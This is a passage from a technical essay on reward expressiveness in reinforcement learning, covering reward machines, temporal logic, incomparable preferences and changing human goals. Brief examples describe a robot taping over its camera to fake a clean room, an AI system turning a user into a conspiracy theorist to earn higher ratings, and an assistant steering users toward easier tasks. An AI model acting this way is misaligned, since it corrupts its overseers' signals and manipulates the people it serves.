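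If a robot has two actions to choose from, remembering its last *k* actions multiplies the number of states by up to 2ᵏ, which is 1,024 for ten actions and about a million for twenty. A robot that remembers everything also never visits the same state twice in one run, so what it learns in one state doesn't help it later in the run unless it can generalise to other states.

Most goals need much less memory than this. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) derives the smallest memory that suffices for a person who decides over a fixed number of periods. Two histories share a memory state if they end in the same physical state, the person is indifferent between them whenever the same plan follows both, and they remain equivalent after any shared next step. At midday, a history with a morning watering and one without must stay separate, because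 the plan "water this afternoon" is bad after the first and good after the second.

Haskell proves that no smaller memory allows step-by-step evaluation of the person's preferences. Under further conditions, the best policy based on this memory is as good as any policy that uses the full history. The evaluation uses one function to combine the present with the future and another to combine the possible futures. It doesn't have to be a discounted sum of rewards, so the framework also covers attitudes to risk that an expected return can't capture.

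However, the construction requires the owner to compare a plan after one past with the same plan after a different past. Nobody can choose between pasts, so the designer would have to rely on what the owner reports.

### A reward machine for an errand

A designer often knows which past events matter and can write them down directly. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) encode these events in a finite automaton, which changes state when they happen and sets the reward according to its current state.

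Suppose a robot must collect the post, deliver it to the office and never cross a wet floor. It starts in a hall that connects to the post room and the office, and a wet passage leads directly from the post room to the office. This task has the same structure as the main example by Toro Icarte and colleagues, in which an agent fetches coffee without breaking any decorations.

The designer first lists the relevant *events*, which are "post", "office" and "wet". A *labelling function* gives the events that occur on each transition. For example, moving from the hall to the post room produces "post". The *machine states*, which record progress, are "empty-handed", "carrying", and the two end states "delivered" and "failed". The table gives the transitions and rewards.

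| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty-handed | Post | Carrying | 0 |
| Empty-handed | Wet | Failed | 0 |
| Empty-handed | Anything else | Empty-handed | 0 |
| Carrying | Office | Delivered | 1 |
| Carrying | Wet | Failed | 0 |
| Carrying | Anything else | Carrying | 0 |

If the robot goes from the hall to the post room, back to the hall and on to the office, its rewards are 0, 0 and 1. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the return is 0.81. If the robot takes the wet passage, the machine moves to "failed" and the return is 0.

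This reward is not Markov if the state is only the robot's location, because moving from the hall to the office earns 1 if the robot is carrying the post and 0 otherwise. To make it Markov, the designer combines the environment and the machine into a *product*, whose states are pairs of a location *s* and a machine state *u*. If an action takes the robot from *s* to *s*′ with some probability, it takes the pair (*s*, *u*) to (*s*′, *u*′) with the same probability, where *u*′ is the machine state that follows *u* after the events on that move. "Hall, empty-handed" and "hall, carrying" are now different states, with values of 0.81 and 1. The best action in the hall is to go to the post room if the robot is empty-handed and to the office if it is carrying the post.

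Toro Icarte and colleagues show that every policy has the same expected return in the product as under the original machine. Any standard learning algorithm therefore works on the product, with its usual guarantees. The "watered today" bit from the plant example is a reward machine with two states.

The robot can also learn faster because it has the machine as well as the rewards. If it wanders into the office empty-handed, it earns nothing, but it can work out that the same move would have earned 1 with the post. It can update its estimates for every machine state this way after each real step, and Q-learning still converges to an optimal policy. Another method in the paper learns a separate policy for each step of the errand. This can be quick, but it may settle on a worse solution. If there were two post rooms, the robot would learn to go to the nearer one even if the other was much closer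 to the office.

### The same errand in temporal logic

*Linear temporal logic* (LTL) is a formal language for statements about infinite sequences of states. Computer scientists first used it to specify how programs should behave. A formula combines facts about a single moment, such as "wet", with "and" (∧), "not" (¬) and other logical connectives, and with four operators for time:

| Operator | Meaning | Example |
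|---|---|---|
| X *a* | *a* is true at the next step | X office: the robot is in the office at the next step |
| F *a* | *a* is true eventually | F office: the robot reaches the office at some point |
| G *a* | *a* is true always | G ¬wet: the robot is never on a wet floor |
| *a* U *b* | *a* stays true until *b* becomes true, which must happen | ¬wet U office: the robot avoids wet floors until it reaches the office |

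The errand has at least two translations. One makes the ban on wet floors permanent:

F(post ∧ F office) ∧ G ¬wet.

The robot must eventually be in the post room and later in the office, and it must never be on a wet floor, even years after the delivery. The other translation ends the ban once the robot has delivered the post:

¬wet U (post ∧ (¬wet U office)).

The reward machine above matches the temporary ban, because it stops as soon as the robot reaches the office with the post. The English instruction "never cross a wet floor" fits both formulas, so the designer must find out which one the owner meant.

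A history either satisfies a formula or violates it, so the natural score for a policy is its probability of satisfying the formula. To turn this into rewards, a program translates the formula into an automaton and takes its product with the environment, as with a reward machine. For the permanent ban, the robot can earn +1 when it delivers the post and −1 if it later steps on a wet floor. If it steps on a wet floor before the delivery, it has failed and earns nothing from then on. Without discounting, the rewards add up to 1 if the history satisfies the formula and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected total is the probability of satisfying the formula.

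Other formulas are harder to convert. "G F dock" requires the robot to keep returning to its dock forever, which cannot be confirmed or ruled out from any finite part of its history. The automaton for such a formula accepts or rejects an infinite history based on which automaton states are visited infinitely often. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, describe several algorithms that replace the formula with an approximation, which becomes exact only as the algorithms' adjustable parameters approach a limit.

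### How discounting distorts a formula

Discounting makes early success worth more than late success, whereas a formula like "eventually deliver the post" is satisfied equally by both. Suppose a robot can take a safe route to the office, which takes six steps and always succeeds, or a shortcut, which takes three steps but fails 10% of the time because it leads onto a wet floor. The safe route satisfies the formula with probability 1, and the shortcut with probability 0.9. But if delivery earns 1 and the discount is 0.9, the safe route is worth 0.9⁵ = 0.59 and the shortcut 0.9 × 0.9² = 0.73, so a robot that maximizes discounted reward takes the shortcut.

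A discount closer to 1 fixes this case. The safe route has the higher value when γ³ is greater than 0.9, or γ is above about 0.966. But if the shortcut fails only one time in a thousand, γ must be above 0.9996. Yang and colleagues note that some algorithms of this kind have a setting that gives the right policy, but it depends on the transition probabilities, which the agent usually doesn't know in advance.

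"Never" causes a different problem. Suppose a robot has a one in 10,000 chance of stepping on a wet floor each minute, forever. It will eventually do so with probability 1, so its probability of satisfying G ¬wet is 0. With a penalty of 1 for the first wet step and a discount of 0.99 per minute, the robot loses only about 0.01 in expected return. A policy with no risk satisfies the formula with probability 1 and incurs no penalty. So a tiny change in the policy can move the probability of satisfying the formula from 0 to 1 while hardly changing the discounted return.

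The discounted return may not misrepresent the owner here. It departs from the formula, but the formula may be stricter than what the owner wants. No robot runs forever, and most owners would see little difference between no risk and a very small one.

### Why some formulas come with no learning guarantee

An agent in an unfamiliar environment has to learn the transition probabilities from experience. A standard guarantee, called *probably approximately correct* (PAC), requires the learning algorithm to find a policy within ε of the best one with probability at least 1 − δ, for any ε and δ the user chooses. The number of steps may grow at most polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, and must not depend on the unknown transition probabilities.

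Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL formula has such a guarantee in every environment if and only if it is *finitary*, meaning that for some fixed *H*, the first *H* steps always settle whether the history satisfies it. "Stay dry for two steps" is finitary, but "eventually reach the office" and "never touch a wet floor" are not.

To see why, suppose the robot faces two stiff doors, one leading to the office and the other to a flooded room, and doesn't know which is which. Each push opens a door with probability *p*. A robot that keeps pushing the correct door will reach the office with probability 1. But until a door opens, its experience is the same whichever door is correct. If a policy succeeds with probability *x*, swapping the rooms behind the doors makes it succeed with probability 1 − *x*, so no policy does well in both cases.

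The robot can therefore do no better than guess until it has seen a door open, and the chance that no door opens in *N* pushes is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. To choose well with probability at least 1 − δ in both versions, it needs

*N* ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − *p*).

For δ = 0.1, this is 161 pushes if *p* is 1 in 100, about 16,000 if it is 1 in 10,000, and about 1.6 million if it is 1 in 1,000,000. Since *p* can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of pushes is enough for every building.

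The proof extends to all formulas that aren't finitary. Each of them has a looping history that leaves the outcome open while the robot stays in the loop. Staying forever satisfies the formula and leaving in a particular way violates it, or the other way round. Yang and colleagues build two environments around this loop, and in both, satisfying the formula amounts to picking the right door.

Discounted rewards avoid the problem because they make slow success nearly worthless. If the doors open once in 10,000 pushes and γ is 0.99, even the correct door is worth only about 0.01, so picking the wrong one loses very little reward. A robot can then meet the guarantee for ε = 0.01 without learning which door leads to the office.

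Yang and colleagues also tested existing algorithms for LTL goals on a problem like the one with the doors. The number of steps needed to find a near-optimal policy 90% of the time rose steeply as *p* fell from 0.1 to 0.001.

The theorem concerns guarantees in the worst environment, so it doesn't show that agents can't learn LTL goals in practice. A designer who knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least, say, one in a thousand can get a guarantee back. Adding a deadline also works, since "deliver the post within 100 steps without touching a wet floor" is finitary. For most errands, a deadline is probably closer to what the owner wants than "eventually". Such formulas are long in LTL, where "stay dry for 100 steps" needs 100 separate terms, but several specification languages have shorter ways to write them.

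### Seventeen ways to state an objective

Subramani and colleagues compared 17 formalisms, or ways to specify an objective, including reward machines and LTL. For all 289 ordered pairs, they determined whether, in every finite environment, the first formalism can express every ranking of policies that the second can.

Markov rewards with a constant discount are among the least expressive formalisms, and reward machines can express everything that these rewards can. None of the more practical alternatives is the most expressive, because each of the five formalisms in the table can express some ranking of policies that the other four cannot.

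| Formalism | How it scores a policy | A goal that suits it | A limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear temporal logic | Probability that the history satisfies a formula | Never touch a wet floor, even once in an endless run | Each history scores 0 or 1, so it cannot put three deterministic policies in strict order in a deterministic environment |
| Limit average reward | Average reward per step in the long run | Keep up the highest steady output, whatever it costs to get started | Differences that occur only early on don't count |
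| Reward machine | Expected discounted return, with rewards that depend on past events | Earn 1 for every day with exactly one watering | A tiny change in a policy can only change its score by a tiny amount |
| Regularised reinforcement learning | Expected discounted return, adjusted for the probabilities of the actions in each state | Earn reward while staying unpredictable | Rewards can't depend on earlier events |
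| Outer nonlinear Markov reward | Any function of the expected return | Succeed at least half the time, with no credit for doing better | Policies with the same expected return must tie |

A more general formalism assigns a utility to every history. It covers both reward machines and LTL, but it can't express the goal of succeeding at least half the time, because maximising expected utility always favours a higher chance of the better history, even when that chance is already above half. The most general formalism is a ranking of all policies, which can express everything by definition.

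Some of the equivalences hold in theory but are not practical. Subramani and colleagues prove that a function applied to the return can express any utility over histories. They choose a Markov reward and a discount that give every history a different return, so the function can map each return to the utility of its history. This function can be too irregular for any algorithm to optimise. A function of several expected returns can express anything that depends on the occupancy measure, but it may need one reward function for every combination of state, action and next state. In an environment with 20 states and four actions, that is 1,600 reward functions.

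Subramani and colleagues conclude that none of the formalisms is both more expressive than the rest and easy to optimise with current methods. They prove the part about expressiveness, but they did not study how hard each formalism is to optimise and only suspect that the most expressive ones are intractable.

The comparison also covers only policies that choose actions from the environment's current state, without memory. For the once-a-day goal, a reward machine that tracks the day ranks the coin-flipping robot highest among robots that observe only their location, which no Markov reward on the location can do. But that robot still fails on half the days. To water exactly once every day, the robot needs access to the machine's state as well as its rewards.

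### Newer reward languages

A reward machine has a fixed number of states, so it can't count without limit. To check that a robot has delivered as many letters as it collected, a machine needs a separate state for every possible number of letters. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) overcomes this limit with a language that can store values in variables. In one example, an agent that moves north any distance must then move south the same distance.

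In an earlier system that used this language, the agent could not see the memory, so the same action in the same state could earn different rewards for no apparent reason. Donnelly and colleagues instead make the memory part of the agent's state, and in their experiments the agents were better at learning tasks that depend on the past. However, the number of states can then be infinite, and Q-learning's usual guarantee covers only finite problems.

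Even tasks that a finite machine can handle may need too many states. If a robot must collect post from ten rooms in any order, the machine has to record which rooms the robot has visited, and there are 1,024 possible sets. With 20 rooms there are over a million. Levina, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks*, identify this kind of task as a weakness of ordinary reward machines and propose a variant called coupled reward machines.

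A designer may also write a formula that is correct but too vague to learn from. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) presents AutoSpec, a method that looks for the step at which the agent keeps failing and makes that part of the specification more precise. In a nine-room environment, the specification required the agent to pass through a middle region that included a trap with no way out. AutoSpec redefined the region to exclude the trap. It can also add a waypoint or an alternative path to the specification.

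Ambadkar and colleagues prove that any history satisfying the refined specification also satisfies the original, so the agent can't succeed by doing something the original forbade. But they take the original as correct. If the designer wrote the temporary ban on wet floors and the owner wanted the permanent one, refining the specification to make learning easier won't reveal the mistake.

### When the agent has to build its own memory

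All these methods assume that somebody gives the agent a suitable memory. Modern agents often have to learn one, with a neural network that carries information from step to step. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) tested five such networks and one without memory on a grid with an invisible path. A step off the path sent the agent back to the start, but the path stayed the same, so the agent had to remember what it had found.

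With a reward only for reaching the end, the networks with memory succeeded in 14% to 20% of tests, and the one without memory in 6%. A bonus for visiting unfamiliar situations raised the best network's success rate to 63%, but another's to only 18%. The researchers then replaced the bonus with a small penalty for each step off the path. The penalty did not change which policy was optimal, but the success rate of all six networks fell to zero. An agent can therefore fail to learn what it needs to remember even when the reward expresses the task perfectly.

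Harutyunyan and colleagues argue that this difficulty calls for a principle besides reward. When the state isn't Markov, they say, intelligent behavior includes organising one's surroundings, as people do when they write notes or tidy a desk. For example, a robot without memory could turn over a card beside the plant whenever it waters, then check the card to see whether it has already watered. Turning the card earns no reward at the time, and the later benefit is hard to trace back to it. Standard algorithms treat the missing information as random noise, so an agent may discover this use of the card only by luck.

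Their proposed principle is *coherence*, a good fit between the agent and its environment, which they express with complex numbers. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent often estimates value by multiplying features of the environment, φ, by weights of its own, *w*. If both are complex, each has a size and an angle, and their product is

|*w*||φ|(cos θ + *i* sin θ),

where θ is the difference between the angles. The real part is ordinary value, and the imaginary part measures how confused the agent is. If both sizes are 1 and the angles differ by 60 degrees, the real part is 0.5 and the imaginary part about 0.87. If the angles match, the real part rises to 1 and the imaginary part vanishes. The agent can therefore increase its value either by earning more reward or by bringing the angles into line.

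Harutyunyan and colleagues describe this in their abstract as a shift from real to complex rewards, but the paper develops complex features, weights and values. It has no algorithm or experiment yet. One obstacle is that complex numbers have no natural order, so "choose the action with the highest value" needs a new definition.

The argument is about how agents learn, and it gives no example of a goal that reward can't express. Harutyunyan and colleagues accept that organising one's surroundings may, and should, end up maximising reward. In the plant example, an ordinary reward for watering once a day already makes turning the card worthwhile.

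### What the record leaves out

Memory can recover only information that reached the agent at some point. Suppose a cleaning robot earns a reward for each camera image, based on how clean the room looks. If someone tapes a photograph of a clean room over the lens, the camera can produce the same image as it would in a clean room, so any reward computed from the image must also be the same. Black tape over the lens causes the same problem, because it produces the same image as a clean room at night.

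The essay *What You See Isn't Always What You Want* shows that better judgment of the images would not solve this. Even a wise and moral person who considered each image at length couldn't score a black one without knowing what else was going on. Whether a reward for images leads to good behavior also depends on what the agent can do. A reward for blue pixels may work well for a robot that can only gather blue blocks, but not for one that also has blue paint.

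A longer record helps in some cases. If the robot covered the lens itself, its history includes picking up the tape, and a reward machine could treat "tape on lens" as a failure. But if a housemate covers the lens while the robot is switched off, the robot's history may be the same as if the room were clean. No automaton or formula applied to that history can then distinguish the two cases. The labelling function in the errand has the same weakness, because a robot whose sensor misses a puddle will satisfy "never wet" according to its own record.

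The designer could add a second camera or inspect the room in person, which would add the missing fact to the record used to compute the reward. Another suggestion, from a reply to the essay, is to base the reward on the agent's internal model of the world instead of its images. An agent with an accurate model would know that the lens is covered. However, the designer must then find the part of the model that corresponds to a clean room, and a slightly wrong match could lead the agent to pursue something else.

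### Whether "some enlarged state works" is testable

The claim that some state lets reward express a goal is very hard to refute if its defender may enlarge the state after seeing each counterexample. With the full history as the state, the claim is true of every goal that amounts to maximising the expected utility of histories. Adding memory still can't help with goals that break the older axioms, such as strict priorities or a low variance, or with goals that depend on facts the history doesn't record. But the claim makes no prediction about goals that merely depend on the past.

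The view becomes testable once the designer names the memory in advance. A proposed memory is too small if it treats two pasts as the same but the owner would judge some continuation differently after each. The location-only model fails this test because watering in the afternoon is good after a dry morning and bad after a wet one. A robot that must deliver every letter it collects needs to distinguish between holding one, two or three letters, since delivering two completes the task in only one of those cases. The number of letters it might hold has no limit, so no finite machine is enough.

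Malegaonkar and colleagues use a condition that can be tested with data in a similar way. A machine state is sufficient if, together with the current observation and action, it predicts the next observation and reward as well as the full history does. If adding earlier events improves the prediction, the machine state leaves out relevant information. But this checks the memory against the rewards the designer chose, not against what the owner wants.

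The designer has to ask the owner whether the memory captures the owner's wishes. Using a single "watered today" bit assumes that the owner's preference for this afternoon depends only on what happened this morning. If the owner says that a second watering is fine today because the robot forgot yesterday, that assumption is wrong. The designer can add another bit for yesterday, and another if last week matters too, but each one can double the number of states. With ten bits, each location may have 1,024 versions, and the designer needs the owner's preferences for each of them.

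## The view that human goals are not orderings of behaviour

Repairing the model with an extra bit of memory, an automaton or a logical formula assumes that the owner already has a ranking of what the robot might do, so the designer only has to find a notation for it. Some philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers reject this assumption. They think that people have values and goals with an internal structure, that these can conflict and change, and that people work out a ranking from them only when they have to choose, if at all.

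### Options that are neither better, worse nor equal

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a person who can stay in a democratic country, where they face a severe risk of poverty, or move to a country with material security but no political freedom. After months of thought, this person may still prefer neither option. A defender of the completeness axiom can reply that the person is indifferent, which the axiom allows.

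The *small-improvement argument*, which the philosopher Ruth Chang helped to make well known, challenges this reply. Suppose an employer abroad raises the salary on offer by 1%. The person clearly prefers moving with the raise to moving without it. If staying and moving were equally good, moving with the raise would have to be better than staying:

stay ∼ move and move⁺ ≻ move together imply move⁺ ≻ stay.

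But a 1% raise would probably leave the person as torn as before. So staying and moving were not equally good, even though neither was better. Chang calls such options "on a par", and others call them incomparable. Abel and colleagues also cite Chang's point that things can only be compared in some respect. A stick can be longer or heavier than a billiard ball, but it can't simply be greater. Using a reward therefore requires one respect that covers everything.

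One objection is that the person has a ranking but doesn't know what it is. Someone who can't tell which of two closed boxes holds more money will still hesitate after seeing a coin go into one of them. The argument is therefore most convincing when the person isn't missing any facts, for example because they have lived in both countries. Under either explanation, a designer who asks the person for a ranking won't get one.

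In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann showed how much of utility theory still holds without completeness. Whenever the person prefers one option to another, a utility function can still give the preferred option a higher number. But a higher number no longer implies a preference, so the function doesn't show which options the person can't rank. A set of utility functions can show this if one option counts as better only when every function in the set agrees. For example, the functions might give freedom different weights between 0.3 and 0.7, and security the rest.

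| Option | Freedom | Security | Value at weight 0.3 | Value at weight 0.5 | Value at weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 10 | 2 | 4.4 | 6 | 7.6 |
| Move | 2 | 10 | 7.6 | 6 | 4.4 |
| Move with the raise | 2 | 10.1 | 7.67 | 6.05 | 4.43 |

Moving with the raise is better than moving without it at every weight, but whether either option is better than staying depends on the weight. A scalar reward must use a single weight. At 0.5, a machine that maximises the reward would push the person to emigrate for a 1% raise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that AI systems could steer people in this way towards careers or forms of society before they have formed a preference.

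The main argument for completeness is that people with gaps in their preferences are easy to exploit. Someone who holds the offer with the raise might swap it for staying, since they prefer neither, then swap staying for the offer without the raise for the same reason, and end up worse off than they started. The philosophers Elliott Thornley and Petersen reply that a person can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option they have already turned down. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree, and conclude that a rational agent doesn't have to maximise expected utility. The reply works, but it makes choices depend on the past, so an MDP of this person's decisions would have to record the offers they have declined.

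### Reasons behind preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that a preference for one option over another leaves out the reason for it. Two people might prefer the same film to another, one because it is more artistic and the other because it is shorter. Their preferences match until someone offers a third film that is both artistic and long. Predicting their choices then requires knowing their reasons.

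Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a framework that models a decision in three stages. The person evaluates the options by separate criteria, such as helpfulness or honesty, then weighs the criteria against one another where possible, and acts on the resulting preferences, which may be incomplete. Observable features alone can't capture these criteria. To judge whether an action was helpful, for instance, one must work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action contributed to it. The paper reports no experiment to test the framework.

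### Goals as programs

Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *Goals as reward-producing programs*, studied goals that people made up. Participants explored a simulated child's bedroom containing balls, blocks and furniture, then invented a single-player game and described its setup, play and scoring in ordinary English. They could try the game and revise it. The researchers dropped games that were unclear, duplicated, too complex or against the rules, which left 98. They translated these by hand into a small programming language they had adapted from a standard language for planning problems.

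In one game, the player throws a ball against a wall, then catches or touches it, and gets a point each time. The program for this game uses a variable for the ball, specifies the order of the events and counts how often the player completes the sequence. Software turns the program into a kind of reward machine, which can score a recording of someone's play.

A table of rewards could give the same scores in that room if the state tracked every ball in flight. But the table would contain only numbers for transitions, whereas the program contains the parts that produce the score. A player can replace the wall with a bin, add a time limit or take the game to another room. Two programs can also give the same scores in one room and different scores in another. For example, "throw balls into the bin" and "throw anything round into the bin" give the same scores if balls are the only round objects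 in the room, but not if there is also an orange.

The participants reused many of the same parts. Ignoring which objects a game involved, the researchers counted 126 distinct structures. The five most common made up 47.5% of all occurrences, but half of the 126 appeared only once.

Davidson and colleagues then built a model that invents games. They made 1,024 damaged copies of each human game by replacing a random piece of its program, and trained a scoring function on 89 features to tell the originals from the copies. An evolutionary search then altered programs at random, sorted them into 2,000 categories by the kinds of play they contained, and kept the highest-scoring program in each. The 98 human games covered only 47 of these categories.

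To evaluate the results, 100 new participants each rated nine games without knowing which ones people had created. The games were split equally between human games, "matched" games that the model produced in the same categories, and "unmatched" games from categories with no human example. The analysis used 892 ratings on seven questions. The table gives some of the estimated differences, on the scale of the researchers' statistical model rather than in points on the five-point rating scale.

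| Question | Human minus matched | Human minus unmatched |
|---|---|---|
| How well do you understand the game? | 0.00 | 1.04 |
| How fun would it be to play? | 0.14 | 1.02 |
| How creative is it? | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| How human-like is it? | 0.20 | 1.40 |

No difference between human and matched games was statistically significant. Human games scored significantly higher than unmatched ones on understanding, fun and human-likeness, but not on creativity.

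This is good evidence that programs can describe such games and that a model can recombine their parts sensibly. It is weaker evidence that the matched games are as good as the human ones. The standard error for human-likeness was 0.27, so the study could have missed a moderate difference, and raters often disagreed. For both human and model games, raters read descriptions that GPT-4 had written from the programs, which may have hidden some differences. The study also doesn't show that people's minds store goals as programs.

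Davidson and Gureckis (2024), in *Toward Complex and Structured Goals in Reinforcement Learning*, had already criticised the practice of distilling all goals directly into reward functions. Representing goals as programs challenges the idea that reward is the basic form of a goal, but not the use of reward as a training signal, since the programs still produce rewards. Some goals may fit neither a reward function nor a program. Davidson and colleagues note that it isn't obvious how to write "I want to do well in school" as a program, and suggest that a probability distribution over programs might work better.

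### Reward as notation

Abel and Ho compare goals to sentences, which have a form (syntax) and a meaning (semantics). "The cat sat under the table" and "under the table sat the cat" differ in form but mean the same thing. In their account, reward is part of the form. A reward of 7 has no meaning by itself, since the scale of rewards is arbitrary. The meaning is the preference over policies that results once someone decides how to add up the rewards.

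We can then ask which changes of notation preserve the meaning. Suppose a runner wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and adds a smaller goal of beating the previous day's training time. If the runner earns a point for each minute gained and loses nothing for getting slower, they can keep collecting points forever by alternating between slow and fast days. Taking away a point for each minute lost removes this incentive. Abel and Ho cite a theorem by Ng and colleagues that generalises this correction. It shows that an added reward is safe if it equals the discounted value of some function after each step minus the function's value before that step.

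Two notations with the same meaning can differ in usefulness. "Eat out less" and "cook at home more" recommend roughly the same behavior, but the second is a better starting point for a plan because it is easier to think of one dish to cook than of all the restaurants to avoid.

Abel and Ho also explain why goals have to be combined before planning. If a rat wants a big piece of cheese straight ahead and a small blue piece to the left of the direct route, its best path curves left. If it wants the big piece and a small pink piece to the right, its best path curves right. The average of these paths runs straight to the big piece and misses both small ones. A rat that wants all three pieces needs a new path that visits each of them.

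The same thing happens with rewards. Adding two reward functions adds their values for every policy, but the policy with the highest total may not be the best for either goal. Multiplying all the rewards for the first goal by ten doesn't change the ranking of policies for that goal, but it can change which policy has the highest total. A person's rankings of behavior for each goal therefore don't determine the ranking for the two goals combined.

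Ringstrom and Schrater (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, want to drop reward altogether. They replace it with one function for the probability that a step achieves the goal, *f*ᵍ, and another for the probability that it violates no constraint, *f*ᶜ. The agent maximises its chance κ of reaching the goal before any violation:

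κ(*x*) = max over actions of [*f*ᵍ*f*ᶜ + (1 − *f*ᵍ)*f*ᶜ × the expected κ of the next state].

The method also records where and when each plan is likely to end, so that the end of one plan can serve as the start of the next. If an agent fetches honey with probability 0.9 and can then fetch flowers with probability 0.8, it completes both errands with probability 0.72. A value function gives only an expected total reward, not the separate probabilities of these events.

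However, the equation has the same form as a return with a variable discount, where *f*ᵍ*f*ᶜ is the reward and (1 − *f*ᵍ)*f*ᶜ is the discount. So for a single goal, Ringstrom and Schrater keep the mathematics of reward and change what the numbers mean. Their case against reward depends on how easily an agent can reuse and combine plans, not on any ordering that reward can't express.

### Goals that change along the way

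People's goals can also change while a machine is pursuing them, sometimes because of what the machine does. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the MDP with a variable for the person's state of mind, which determines how that person evaluates each action.

In one of their examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first Bob rates being shown one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further one at 100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, converting him gives a positive total over any period longer than two steps, although the original Bob would never have wanted to be converted.

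Adding Bob's state of mind to the state doesn't solve the problem, although adding "watered today" solved it for the plant. The enlarged state records which version of Bob exists at each step, but the designer still has to decide which version's ratings count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers and find a flaw in each. The table lists four of these answers.

| Whose judgment counts | Argument for it | What can go wrong |
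|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | They are the one living through it | The system gains by making the person easier to please |
| The person at the start | The system should have no reason to change what they want | The person can't change their mind, and the system may change them anyway |
| The person at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Any manipulation is acceptable if the person ends up satisfied |
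| Every version of the person that could arise, each of whom must find the result at least as good as inaction | No version of the person is worse off | Often only inaction qualifies, as in Bob's case |

The problem in the second row is less obvious than the others. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. A system that follows his initial wishes encourages him to become one. He then dislikes the life and rates it at −10 per step, but the system keeps him a poet.

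Once a designer chooses one of the rules that score whole histories, the problem becomes an ordinary MDP again, though the state may have to include the history. The numbers in Bob's example don't determine which rule to choose, because they could also describe a child who hates piano lessons at first and later loves them. Many people would welcome the influence in that case.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are the wrong target for a general assistant. They accept learned rewards for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people willingly trade quality against cost or time against comfort. For a broader system, they propose that everyone with a stake in it negotiate standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant.

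Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also see a use for incomparability in designing AI assistants. An assistant that adds up rewards across many tasks has a reason to persuade its user to request easier ones. It would not have this reason if it had no preference between histories with different sequences of tasks. They say it is unclear, however, how to build such gaps in preference into a system at scale.

With role standards, the designer does not have to choose one version of a person as the authority, but hard cases remain. Suppose a user asks an assistant to refuse all future requests for unhealthy food, and a month later orders it to get a hamburger. The designer must decide what a good assistant would do, and people may disagree about that as much as about which request to obey.

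### What reward corresponds to in people

Reinforcement learning is also a theory of how humans and other animals learn, so philosophers have asked what, if anything, serves as reward in people. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) argues that reward has to be both a signal simple enough for the brain to produce from birth and what the person is ultimately trying to achieve, and that these two requirements are hard to meet together.

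On one view, which de Font-Reaulx calls nativism, reward is an innate signal produced by things like food, sex and injury. This fits the standard theory of learning well. If a mouse hears a sound and then unexpectedly gets cheese, the signal raises the value the mouse attaches to the sound. But nativism implies that science and love are only means to such signals, and that the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that triggers them.

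On a rival view, reward is the satisfaction of goals that people acquire, such as proving a theorem or seeing their children flourish. This describes what people want better, but it has trouble explaining where new goals come from. If people learn their goals, that learning needs a target, which is what the goals were supposed to provide.

De Font-Reaulx's solution is to treat reward signals as evidence about a hidden quantity, "basic value", which the mind tries to estimate and maximise, much as signals from the eye are evidence about distance. On this view, pressing the button produces misleading evidence, like an optical illusion. Other information can also correct the estimate, so a person who wants a donut may want it less after reading that it has 600 calories. Standard learning methods can still find the right values if the signals are correct on average, but not if they are systematically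 wrong, as when the sweetness of sugar is taken as a sign of healthy food.

If this is right, much of what looks like a change in goals is a change in evidence about a target that stays the same. The theory would then give a reason to discount the converted Bob's ratings, if one could show that his new enthusiasm is misleading evidence. But that is hard to show, because the theory defines basic value only by its role in motivation. The theory also assumes that the mind aims at a single quantity, so it doesn't explain why a small raise fails to settle the emigrant's choice.

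### The reply that every goal induces an ordering

Defenders of orderings can answer that a goal must favor some actions over others to guide choice. Abel and Ho speculate that any account of goals that relates to experience will reduce to some kind of preference relation. Davidson's programs fit this idea, since a program that scores recordings of play also ranks them. A standard for assistants at least separates acceptable policies from unacceptable ones. It therefore still makes sense to ask whether a reward can reproduce a given ordering, even for goals that begin as programs or standards.

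The reply doesn't show that the ordering is complete, that it obeys the other axioms, or that it stays the same over time. The emigrant will eventually leave or stay, but this may only mean that they had to do one or the other. The reply also doesn't show that people start from an ordering. Abel and colleagues describe preferences as "just another language" for goals and expect there are others.

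Finding an ordering that fits is also too easy. Every deterministic policy is optimal under some reward, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that even an agent that does nothing maximises some utility function. An ordering is informative only if it predicts choices that nobody used to construct it. Suppose someone watches a child throw balls into a bin and fits a table of rewards to every throw. If the child's parents replace the bin with a bucket, the table has no entries for the bucket. But the program "throw balls into a container" predicts that the child will aim for the bucket, and the next throw can prove that prediction wrong.

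## Whether people's preferences obey the axioms that reward requires

The four views of what reward can represent disagree about whether people's preferences satisfy the axioms in the theorem by Bowling and colleagues. They also disagree about whether a designer may enlarge the state whenever a goal doesn't fit, as the defenders of memory and automata propose, and about whether a ranking of behavior is the right thing to look for.

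Experiments are most directly relevant to the first question. Researchers have argued about the independence axiom since the 1950s. Separate research on how people judge experiences that unfold over time is relevant to the fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference.

### A sure gain and a long shot

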